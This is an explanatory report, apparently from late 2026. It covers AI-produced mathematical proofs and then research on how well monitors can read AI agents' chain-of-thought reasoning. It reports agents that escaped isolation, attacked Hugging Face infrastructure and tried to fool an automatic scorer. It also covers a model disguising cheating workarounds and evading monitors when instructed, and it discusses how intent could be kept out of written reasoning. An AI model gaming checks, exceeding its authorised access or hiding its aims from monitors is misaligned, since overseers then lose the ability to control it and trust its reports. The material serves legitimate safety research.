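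People used the model to prepare the manuscripts, and it then wrote the Lean proofs of these results. None of the ten had been peer-reviewed when SiliconANGLE reported on them on 2 August. Two of the results drew complaints about credit. One shows that some groups (algebraic structures that can describe symmetry) cannot be approximated by simpler ones in a particular way, which settles a central question in the field. Its key step combined ideas from papers from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the later paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". The other result, on how densely spheres can fill a space with very many dimensions, relied on an argument that the mathematician Stephen Miller and a collaborator had published in 2016.

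People also solve many open problems by combining known ideas, so this doesn't make the results trivial. Bloom had previously criticised the use of Erdős problems as a measure of AI, because many of the ones models had solved were obscure and easy. He exempts problems 146 and 183, both from the August batch, and the unit-distance conjecture, and calls their solution "a watershed moment". OpenAI says the mathematical arguments came entirely from the model, but this has not been independently confirmed.

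### Navier–Stokes and the unreleased model

On 8 September, five days after Astra's release, OpenAI announced the most famous mathematical result of the autumn, a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) attributes the solution to an internal OpenAI system rather than to Astra. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can become infinite in a finite time, called a blowup. OpenAI's proof concludes that a blowup can occur when an outside force acts on the fluid, a case that the official problem allows.

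About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and another model then took 17 hours to put it into Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that OpenAI's paper acknowledges the work of mathematicians as well as models. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had been working on related equations with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, questioned whether OpenAI had drawn on drafts that the pair kept in OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of that work before it became public.

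Mathematicians believe the theorem is true. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for the problem, said on 11 September that the question had "apparently been settled", but its rules require two years in print and general acceptance before it will consider a solution. The 166-page written proof is less well established, because Bastounis and colleagues found places where it does not match the Lean code. In one, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the corresponding Lean theorem needs five and so proves less. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that Lean has not checked it. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

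The written proof is also very hard to follow. The mathematician Javier Gómez-Serrano said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) that "the paper is not written for humans." This resembles opaque reasoning, but the safety problem is different. A computer can verify a theorem even if nobody understands the proof, but no comparable checker exists for what a model intends when it runs commands on a network.

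On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from what ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026) describes as the same unreleased model. This time the company disclosed that it had tried roughly 4,000 problems, which makes about one group of results for every eleven problems. The true success rate could be higher, because OpenAI published only what it judged significant, or lower, because some of the proofs may be wrong. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's most intensive consumer service.

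About 42% of the main results had a Lean version soon after the release, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). Human readers must check the rest. Within a day, OpenAI had withdrawn three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. The remaining claims include proofs of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important statement about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and of a weak form of the Riemann hypothesis. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not yet confirmed these proofs and that the independent advisory group OpenAI had consulted did not endorse the findings. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, however, said the group had confirmed them.

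OpenAI says nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat this as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. As of October, OpenAI had not disclosed the model's name. Outsiders therefore cannot match its mathematics to cyber or monitorability results for the same model, so they cannot yet tell from these proofs whether it has all three properties.

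### Later claims, and other developers

OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. The third was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the framework behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis, which is half of another Clay prize problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied with the proof, after checking that the Lean code corresponded to the problem. They published about a million lines of Lean, but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they do not claim to understand fully.

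Anthropic's models have produced results of similar importance. On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how prime numbers are distributed, in 17 million lines of Lean. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the organisations that maintain Lean and support its library certified the statement and the proof the next day. No person had yet read the whole proof. Alpöge chose the approach, but he admits that he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. On the same day he and Buckmaster claimed to have shown that a solution to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up with no outside force. Nobody can fully check that claim until they release a missing file of numerical data.

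Famous results like these are a poor guide to how models rank. In July Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem about polynomials, and said he had found it with Claude Fable 5. Less than two months later the same model scored zero on Epoch's Erdős set.

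## What written reasoning reveals to a monitor

The same command on a computer network can be part of an assigned test, an honest mistake or a deliberate break-in. An agent's chain of thought can help a monitor tell these apart, but only if the agent writes down the relevant reasoning and the monitor can follow it.

### Why reasoning should appear in the text

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the standard case for monitoring a model's written reasoning. Researchers at rival laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, wrote it with colleagues at AISI and several universities. The paper gives two reasons to expect a model's reasoning to show up in its text: hard tasks force the model to write its reasoning out, and models tend to do so even when they don't need to.

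The argument from necessity is based on the limited serial depth of transformers, the type of network behind nearly all frontier models. A transformer can pass a result from its upper layers back to its lower ones only by writing a token, so the text acts as its working memory.

This shows only that the model must write something. The text is readable only if the model also uses words in roughly their ordinary senses, which it learns to do in pretraining on human writing. Korbak and colleagues thought the models of 2025 met both conditions, because these models had to use the chain of thought as working memory on hard enough tasks and "by default, humans can understand this chain of thought."

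The argument can fail in several ways. The harmful task may be easy, since deleting a database can take a single command. A model may become able to do more reasoning inside its layers, so that fewer tasks require it to write. Its text may drift from ordinary language. It may also have to write out some of its reasoning but not the incriminating part, as when an agent works out in plain English how to get past a login page without writing why it wants to.

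Models' tendency to think aloud fills some of these gaps, but it is only a habit. It exists partly because developers usually reward the final answer and not the reasoning. Training therefore puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good, and a model may write things there that it has learned to keep out of its answers. The habit could weaken if training rewards brevity or if the model has learned that someone reads its reasoning.

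A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of misconduct, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the model behaved well, unless the task was too hard to do without writing out the reasoning. In 2025 Korbak and colleagues could not say how much of monitoring's success came from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their tendency to do so even when they don't need to.

OpenAI has since tested the necessity argument on Astra. It gave the model a software task and a secret mathematics problem, and told it to hide the answer in its code without a monitor noticing. Astra solved the problems, which typically took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, but a monitor that could see both its reasoning and its actions caught it every time. The monitor had been looking for an irrelevant mathematics task, a clue that a monitor in real use would not have. Still, the result fits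 the necessity argument for tasks that need long reasoning.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what readable reasoning can add to a record of actions. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to communicate. About 700 of them joined the attack.

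Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and their written reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Someone who saw only their actions might have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers to their test. METR had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The model found an interest in the scorer in 97 of them and judged this the main motive for about 60. For roughly 30, it judged the main motive to be finding solutions or other agents' records. METR did not check these labels closely and thought that the two motives often overlapped.

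A developer can restrict access to the answers if agents are stealing them, but if agents are attacking the scorer because their tasks are impossible, the developer also needs to remove those tasks.

The reasoning also showed that many agents knew they had exceeded their limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF [Hugging Face] infra." Another described the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Investigators could hardly have told from the commands alone whether the agents misunderstood their limits or ignored them.

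Agents also looked for ways to falsify the record of their actions, but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. METR is not sure why. It suggests one possible explanation, which is that OpenAI avoids training on chains of thought, so the agents may have learned not to worry about a scorer reading them.

Reading the transcripts was slow and expensive, and it happened after the damage was done. Many ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, which cost about $400,000 in computing credits. Sol made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. It was also one of the models under investigation, although it accounted for only about 5% of the agents. Nearly all the others were copies of an internal research model. Astra was not involved, so the case doesn't show how much Astra's reasoning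 would reveal.

### How testers score monitorability

An incident cannot show how often monitoring works, because nobody knows what the investigators missed. To measure a success rate, testers need cases in which they already know the right answer. OpenAI uses a suite of such cases from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), by Melody Guan and colleagues. One model performs a task, and a monitor then answers a question about what the model did. The suite has three kinds of test:

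- **Intervention tests** change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and ask the monitor whether the change influenced the answer.
- **Process tests** use problems with few valid solutions, such as a physics question that requires particular theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took.
- **Outcome-property tests** ask the monitor to predict something measurable about the result, such as whether a coding agent cheated.

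Testers also vary what the monitor can see. A reasoning-only monitor gets the task and the chain of thought. An action-only monitor gets the task, the model's commands and their results, and the model's final output. A full-context monitor gets all of this, and OpenAI uses this kind to monitor Astra in practice.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes the suite's score, g-mean², as the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. Suppose a model cheats in 100 runs and works honestly in another 100. If the monitor flags 90 of the cheating runs and clears 80 of the honest ones, its true positive rate is 0.9, its true negative rate is 0.8, and the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

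Because the rates are multiplied, a monitor that flags everything scores zero, as its true negative rate is zero. A monitor that flips a coin would score 0.25 on average, the most that blind guessing can achieve. A score of 0.72 is far above chance, but it could still be poor in practice, where cheating may be rare. If one run in 1,000 involved cheating, the monitor in this example would raise about 200 false alarms for every real case.

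In an intervention test, a monitor can raise a false alarm by reporting that a hint had influence when there was no hint, or when there was one but it made no difference. To account for both, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) scores these tests using the geometric mean of the two true negative rates, which is the square root of their product.

The scores also depend on which model is used as the monitor. OpenAI used GPT-5.6 Sol for its Astra results, and a better monitor might extract more information from the same text.

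### Astra against GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI ran these tests without giving the models any extra incentive to evade the monitor. On average, Astra was harder to monitor than Sol from its reasoning alone at most lengths of chain of thought. It was also harder to monitor with the full view at most lengths of output. The action-only monitor was the only one that did better with Astra than with Sol.

Most of the gap in the reasoning-only scores comes from how little Astra writes. Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor because evidence has more chances to appear in them. At medium reasoning effort, Astra's chains were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty, and Astra scored lower in almost every test environment. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer chains of similar length, and it largely closed in three environments: ShadeArena, in which the model has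 a covert side task; Impossible Coding Tasks, which tests for cheating on programming problems; and Health Queries: Missing Evidence.

The gap persisted in Destructive Actions and in Health Queries: Patient Opinion. In both environments, the testers' change to the input shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave a rationale that looked independent of the change. Similarly, a doctor might let a patient's opinion sway a diagnosis but record only the clinical findings. Longer notes would not help a reader if they still left out the patient's influence.

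Comparing chains of equal length helps explain the decline but does not make it less serious, because a monitor in real use has to work with the short chains that Astra actually writes. The comparison also mixes effort settings, since Astra generally has to run at a higher setting than Sol to write as much.

Astra's wording accounts for a little of the gap. In short chains of equal length on Impossible Coding Tasks, Astra scored lower than Sol. OpenAI attributes this mostly to the monitor's threshold for treating text as suspicious. But Astra's chains also tended to describe a cheating workaround as ordinary code organisation, while Sol's described it more openly as getting round a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

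The better action-only scores do not compensate for much. They reflect a real improvement in two environments, Patient Opinion and the science test GPQA Encoded, where Astra's final answers acknowledged the outside influence more often than Sol's did. In ShadeArena, Astra scored higher only because it was worse than Sol at concealing a leak of confidential figures. In two other environments, OpenAI attributed the difference mainly to the monitor's mistakes in judging Sol.

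Astra's lower monitorability also makes some of the evidence for its better behaviour less certain. OpenAI had both models redo the last step of 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and a monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. But the monitor relied on the chain of thought, where Astra tends to reveal less. This could explain the whole difference only if the monitor detected Astra's misconduct at less than half the rate it detected Sol's. Other tests, based on the models' actions, also favoured Astra. In simulated workplaces, for example, it caused unintended outcomes in 3.4% of cases, against 18.8% for Sol. Astra's conduct therefore probably did improve, though perhaps by less than the flag counts indicate.

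When OpenAI told the models to evade monitoring, Astra escaped detection more often than Sol, in some tests even with the full view.

### Control over the chain of thought

Testers measure CoT controllability with harmless instructions. CoT-Control, the test suite OpenAI used for Astra, contains more than 13,000 tasks. Each combines a question from an established benchmark with one rule for the chain of thought, such as avoiding certain keywords, using only lowercase letters or adding a given word to every sentence.

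A longer chain of thought gives the model more opportunities to break the rule, so OpenAI compares models at similar lengths. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. The increase appeared on all three sets of questions that OpenAI reported and for all eight types of rule.

In one example, the models had to alternate upper-case and lower-case letters while solving a physics problem. Much of GPT-5.5's chain of thought was about whether and how to follow this rule, which it then broke. Sol replaced most of its prose with symbols but still broke the rule. Astra followed the rule from the start and wrote a short solution. All three models answered the question correctly.

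AISI found the same trend in its own test, where Astra followed the rule in 93% of samples and Sol in 48%. These figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's 60.9% and 16.1%, which cover only one range of lengths. AISI also found that control falls considerably over longer stretches of reasoning. That decline offers some protection on tasks such as network intrusions, if the model still has to reason at length to do them.

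Following a rule about capital letters is very different from hiding a motive, and the evidence connecting the two is mixed. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis, 2026) compared controllability with monitorability across twelve models, using six tests from the Guan suite. It measured how closely the two rankings agreed, on a scale from −1 (exactly opposite) to 1 (identical).

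On a physics test, models that were better at adding or restyling text tended to be easier to monitor, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.74. Models that were better at leaving things out tended to be harder to monitor, with correlations of −0.55 for omitting a given word and −0.37 for avoiding the first person. The pattern was weaker or absent on the other tests, and on one of them every correlation was positive. Twelve models are too few to establish whether the pattern holds, especially since most models scored near the top or bottom of the scale on several of the tests.

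Those rules are probably more relevant, because a dishonest model would need to leave things out. Astra also improved on them, since keyword avoidance was among the eight types of rule in OpenAI's test. The mixed results are a reason not to treat controllability as a direct measure of concealment, but they give no particular reason to think Astra's increase is harmless.

Low scores can also understate a model's control over its written reasoning, which makes them less reassuring. Van Deventer and colleagues found that two open-weight models, Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, begin almost every chain of thought with the word "Okay". This opening immediately breaks a rule that applies from the first word, such as writing only in capitals. The test counts this as a lack of control, but the model might still be able to change what it writes later.

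### Compressed wording

A monitor also has to understand what it reads. AISI found that Astra reasons in a more compressed style than Sol or GPT-5.5. People can generally follow its raw reasoning, but it contains more phrases with no clear meaning. AISI expects some, but not all, of these phrases would make sense with the right context. For instance, a phrase might refer to a classification level in OpenAI's rules on cyber requests.

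AISI reached this conclusion from single exchanges. It also has early evidence that Astra's reasoning may become less legible in later turns of longer tasks. That could matter a great deal in cyber work, where an agent may take hundreds of turns. AISI did not test whether Astra can evade a monitor, and it makes no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

The problem predates Astra. METR found excerpts from the Hugging Face agents' reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of context. In some of the passages it paraphrased, it marked phrases it could not understand.

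Clearly worded reasoning can also leave out something important, so Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) proposed two separate measures in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, which is hard when a derivation is complete but written in private shorthand. Coverage is whether the text contains everything a person would need to reach the same output, so clear prose that skips the decisive step has poor coverage.

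Astra's written reasoning appears to have lost some coverage and some legibility. Its empty chains and missing influences are failures of coverage, and its unexplained phrases are failures of legibility. A monitor that learns Astra's shorthand could understand its compressed phrases, but could not recover reasoning that Astra never wrote.

### Models from other developers

OpenAI's system card compares Astra only with other OpenAI models, so it cannot show whether Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also became harder to monitor in 2026. In October 2025, almost a year before Astra's release, Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that several frontier models were highly monitorable on difficult benchmarks. Their method measures how a model reasons by default, not how well it could deceive a monitor.

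Van Deventer and colleagues also measured controllability in open-weight models, scoring them from 0 to 1 on how well they followed rules for their chains of thought. The average was 0.03 for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, 0.08 for Qwen3-32B and 0.50 for GLM-5.2, which is by far the largest of the three. Substantial control is therefore not unique to OpenAI's models. These scores are not comparable with Astra's, because the questions were mostly easier and the chains were not matched by length.

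Another open-weight comparison suggests that a model can write less without becoming harder to monitor. DiffusionGemma, a variant of Google's Gemma, refines a whole block of text at a time instead of producing one token after another. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) compares it with Gemma on tests from the Guan suite. DiffusionGemma wrote less reasoning on every test, but its monitorability was similar. This may be partly because it still wrote its blocks in sequence, each building on the last, which kept much of its reasoning in text. The comparison also left out the only publicly available outcome-property test, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it and there was nothing for the monitor to detect.

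## What a model can do without writing its reasoning down

A monitor cannot read reasoning that a model never writes, so it matters how much the model can work out internally before producing text. The model's design sets an upper limit on this, and tests that forbid written reasoning show how much the model can do within that limit.

### Serial depth

An ordinary transformer turns each token of its input into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model adds information from the lists of earlier tokens to each token's list, a step called attention, and then does further arithmetic on the result. After the last layer, it converts the latest token's list into a probability for every possible next token and picks one.

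Information can move from lower layers to higher ones and from earlier tokens to later ones, but never from higher layers to lower ones. A result the model computes at layer 60 is therefore available only to the layers above it, for that token and all later ones. If each layer can do one step of an argument, a 100-layer model can do at most 100 steps in a row before it writes anything. A longer input lets the model do more calculations in parallel, but hardly increases the number it can do in a row.

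Writing a token gets round this limit because the new token enters at the bottom layer as part of the next input. After ten tokens, the chain can be about ten times as long. But each link has to fit into a token. A model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens can pass on at most 16 bits with each one, while its internal list may hold thousands of numbers. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through many tokens, which a monitor can read.

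Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measurement. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through a readable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula for a standard transformer:

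depth ≈ *L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

*L* is the number of layers, *d* is the length of each token's list, *S* is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add many pairs of numbers at the same time, so adding eight numbers takes three rounds instead of seven steps. A hypothetical model with 100 layers, lists of 16,384 numbers and a text of about a million tokens would have a depth of 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the number of layers would double the depth, but doubling the length of the lists would add only 400, and doubling the length of the text would add only 100.

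Making an ordinary transformer bigger therefore adds depth slowly. Sheffield and colleagues found that open-weight models have become only a little deeper in recent years, and that no open-weight model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000.

The measure depends on a model's design, not on how clearly the model writes. Text counts as readable if the model learned to produce it from human material in pretraining, even if later training has garbled it, so Astra's compressed phrases don't increase its depth. Depth is also only an upper limit on how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. A developer can train a model to do in one pass through its layers what it used to write out in several steps, which hides more of the reasoning without increasing the model's depth.

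### How a looped transformer works

*Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Two layers convert the input into an internal form, four layers run repeatedly, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token. With 32 loops, the eight layers are equivalent in depth to 2 + (4 × 32) + 2 = 132 layers.

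The repeated layers update a working state, which is one list of numbers for each token and starts out random. In every loop, they combine the previous state with the converted input to produce a new state. Without the input in every loop, the process would be unstable.

The number of loops varied randomly during training, averaging 32, so whoever runs the finished model can choose the number. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the model scored 0% with one loop and 35% or 42% with 32 loops, depending on how strictly the testers marked the answer format. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, the model nearly reached its best score with eight loops. The model could also write out its working on GSM8K, so looping added to written reasoning rather than replacing it.

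Once this model has picked a token, it discards the working state and starts the next token from fresh random numbers, so the number of loops limits how much it can compute before it writes each token. COCONUT, a method from Meta, has no such limit, because it feeds the model's whole internal state back into the bottom layer in place of a word. Sheffield and colleagues point out that a thousand of these hidden steps would give the model a thousand times the depth of a single pass.

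A looped model can easily be changed to start each token from the previous token's final hidden state. Geiping and colleagues did this without retraining their model, and it settled on an answer one or two loops sooner. But the change removes the limit on how much reasoning the model can do without writing it down. Even without the change, a developer can increase a looped model's depth after training by running more loops, whereas an ordinary transformer's depth is fixed. Geiping and colleagues ran their model with 64 loops.

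### The dispute over Astra's architecture

The Information reported that Astra uses loops, but OpenAI has not published the model's design. Pachocki responded that the depth of Astra's computation graph (the network of calculations that leads from input to output) was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's 2023 model. If so, Astra's computation is far shallower than that of a model with a thousand hidden steps.

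This is less reassuring than it sounds, because GPT-4 may not be the right comparison. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. Ordinary scaling would take years to produce even a doubling. But their estimate is a guess based on public statements, and Pachocki's wording is also compatible with no increase in depth.

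A more serious objection concerns the key-value (KV) cache, the memory a transformer keeps as it works. For every token, each layer stores entries that the model uses, through attention, to process later tokens. A looped model normally keeps a separate set of entries for each loop, so its memory use grows with the number of loops. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes this memory growth as a serious obstacle to running many loops, which gives developers a reason to share entries between them. Geiping and colleagues tried this by limiting the number of sets. With a limit of 16, the 17th loop overwrites the entries from the first. Sharing did not hurt their model's performance on a conversation test, although it reportedly made another small looped model worse.

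Sharing lets results from later loops on one token reach earlier loops on the next. When the model begins its first loop on a new token, it reads what it stored in its 17th loop on the previous token. It can build on that for another 16 loops and store the result for the token after that. A model with a limit of 32 loops per token could therefore run a chain of about 16,000 loops over 1,000 tokens, even if the tokens were meaningless filler. Sheffield and colleagues agree that depth would grow in proportion to the number of tokens in a design like this.

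In his statement, Pachocki did not specify whether he meant the depth for one token or for a whole answer. No public evidence shows that Astra shares its notes in this way, but if it did, the statement would be badly misleading about whole answers.

The programmer who raised this objection also looked for signs of it in Astra's behaviour. He gave OpenAI's models randomly generated lists of small calculations, such as subtracting one variable from another, and asked for the final value with no written working. Astra could handle about four times as many steps as GPT-5.6 Sol before its success rate fell to half. However, Astra could sometimes predict the result through statistical shortcuts without doing every step. All the models did worse on new versions that removed the most obvious shortcuts, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

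Astra can probably follow longer chains than its predecessors without writing them down. But its threefold lead is roughly what one would expect from a model two or three times as deep, and better training could also have contributed. Astra also still had a limit. If its depth grew with the length of the text, it should have handled long lists much better, although its errors would have accumulated. The result fits a modest increase in depth at least as well as an unlimited one.

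Looping might help people see what a model is doing. Because Geiping and colleagues trained their model with varying numbers of loops, it can predict the next token after any loop. They used this to save computing power by stopping when two consecutive loops gave nearly the same prediction. A developer could also record the predictions to see how they change from loop to loop. Some researchers who have worked with small looped models think this makes them easier to decode than ordinary models of the same depth. Still, a series of predictions for one token is much less informative than a written argument, and it would not show why a prediction changed.

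Whether people can read a model's intermediate states makes a huge difference to its opaque depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* puts the depth of an ordinary Gemma model at no more than 21,235. The limit for DiffusionGemma is 608,016, or 28.6 times as much, if nobody can read the state it passes between refinement steps. If people can read that state, the limit is 23,571. (These come from an automated tool that calculates upper bounds, so they are not directly comparable with Sheffield and colleagues' figure of 17,000.)

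### Measuring the no-CoT time horizon

The no-CoT time horizon is the length of problem, in skilled-human time, that a model solves half the time with no written reasoning. To estimate it, testers have the model answer many problems immediately and fit a logistic curve, which is shaped like an S, to the results:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* × ln(*t* / *T*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model solves a problem that takes a person time *t*, and *a* is a negative number that sets how quickly *p* falls as *t* increases. *T* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which the right-hand side is zero and *p* is 50%.

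Gould and Ward (2026), in *Think Fast*, tested models on more than 30,000 questions from 43 benchmarks. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every year for six years, and that GPT-5.5's was just over 3 minutes. GPT-5.5 could also solve, without writing any reasoning, half of the problems for which o3-mini, an older reasoning model, needed about 1,500 tokens. Their median forecast was that the time horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

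Astra seems to have passed the 2030 figure in 2026. AISI measured Astra's horizon at 30.9 minutes and GPT-5.6 Sol's at 3.6 minutes, in results included in OpenAI's system card. This 8.6-fold increase, or about three doublings, would have taken about three years on the earlier trend. However, AISI's test covers only mathematics, while the forecast was for a wide range of tasks.

Contamination may also have inflated Astra's figure, since many competition problems are available online with their answers. Astra's lead on the randomly generated calculations can't come from memorized answers, but that lead was smaller.

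There is also some evidence that Astra works out answers to competition problems rather than only remembering them. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up to *Think Fast*, reports that Astra's accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%, when testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each problem. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more tokens over which to calculate before it answers. A model that only remembered answers should gain little from the extra tokens.

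In the follow-up, the testers also tried to estimate Astra's horizon on 37 of the original benchmarks, but many were too easy, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. Without enough long problems that Astra fails, the data don't constrain the curve at long task lengths, and the fit to the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. The testers then added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 18.7 minutes. When they instead removed the benchmarks on which Astra's performance did not vary, the estimate was 9.2 minutes.

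The testers concluded that Astra's horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, and almost certainly between 8 minutes and an hour. One reader objected to counting assumed failures as data. The testers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, so it would be very unlikely to solve problems that take days. That seems reasonable, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that Astra would fail those problems. Astra is clearly better than GPT-5.5, but it is unclear by how much.

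Even an accurate horizon would be a poor guide to the model's reliability. In the fit that gave 18.7 minutes, doubling the length of a problem cuts the odds of success by only about a third, so Astra reaches 80% success only on problems that take a person about a minute and a half. The horizon also varies by task, from about 24 minutes for competition mathematics to 1.5 minutes for Sudoku and 17 seconds for the Tower of London, a puzzle psychologists use to test planning.

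### Whether Astra can do dangerous work silently

A model with a long horizon in mathematics may still need to write a great deal to attack a computer system. The follow-up included some programming and cyber tasks, with no written reasoning allowed:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Competitive programming | 54% | 79% |
| Turning a plain description into a command | 77% | 85% |
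| Short command-line tasks from a cyber benchmark | 88% | 87% |

Astra's large gain in mathematics did not carry over to the cyber benchmark, though GPT-5.5 had left little room for improvement there. Even before Astra, models could evidently do small pieces of cyber work without written reasoning. All of these tasks are far simpler than finding and exploiting a zero-day.

Astra initially took 29 hours to exploit a hardened browser. That is machine time, so it can't be compared with a horizon in human minutes, but it covers a very large number of written steps. Greater depth would not have made most of those steps unnecessary, because however much a model can work out without writing, it often has to run a program to find out how the program behaves, and both the command and the result are text. Using many sub-agents doesn't avoid this either. According to Sheffield and colleagues, the sub-agents'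 depths can't be added together as long as they communicate in readable text.

A model could still write its commands without writing any reasons for them, and use the commands and their results as its working memory. OpenAI saw this on a smaller scale when it told Astra to attack a decoy system. Some successful attacks contained no chain of thought, but a monitor with access to the actions caught all of them. A decoy is presumably much easier to attack than a hardened browser.

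OpenAI has no current plans to offer a setting that turns Astra's reasoning off, but Astra can still answer without writing any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* got it to do this by setting its effort to low and telling it to answer immediately.

Hiding reasoning that a task requires is harder. In one OpenAI test, the models had to identify a historical official while keeping their chain of thought on anything except the question. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still gave the right name, but that question mainly tests memory. When a task needed long reasoning, as OpenAI's secret mathematics problems did, Astra could not hide the work. If the same is true of exploits, Astra would have to write readable notes about a browser's flaws to attack it.

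An agent's notes might not reveal what it is trying to do. Suppose a company asks an agent to check its network for weaknesses, and the agent writes careful notes on which accounts can reach which servers. The same notes would be useful for stealing data. If the agent also intended to steal data, it would only have to leave that intention out of the notes, and deciding to steal the data might take very little thought.

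Readers of the follow-up disagreed about how much this matters. One argued that even four minutes is enough for a person to think about escaping and choose harmless-looking actions that would help, and that a model could do this repeatedly during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too short to plan an ambitious project or get past good monitors, if the companies are competent.

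Both use minutes of human time as a measure of planning, but most of the benchmarks measure something else. Astra's 17 seconds on the Tower of London suggests that, when it doesn't write its reasoning down, it is far weaker at planning than at mathematics, at least on puzzles of that kind.

The design of a transformer also makes it easier to keep a simple aim than to develop a complicated plan without writing it down. Later tokens can read the internal states of earlier ones, so an aim could persist without appearing in the text. But in an ordinary transformer, each new step of an unwritten plan would have to happen at a higher layer than the previous step, and the model would soon run out of layers. On very long tasks, an agent may have to replace its earlier text with a written summary. The old internal states then disappear, and the aim would have to form again from the summary.

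Astra therefore probably cannot find and exploit a zero-day in a hardened product without writing out a lot of reasoning, or work out a long covert plan without writing any of it down. It may well be able to carry out short harmful actions without explanation, or use openly written work for a simple purpose that it never mentions. The written reasoning could look entirely normal, so to catch this a monitor would have to compare the agent's actions with the user's request.

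## Whether the three rise together across models

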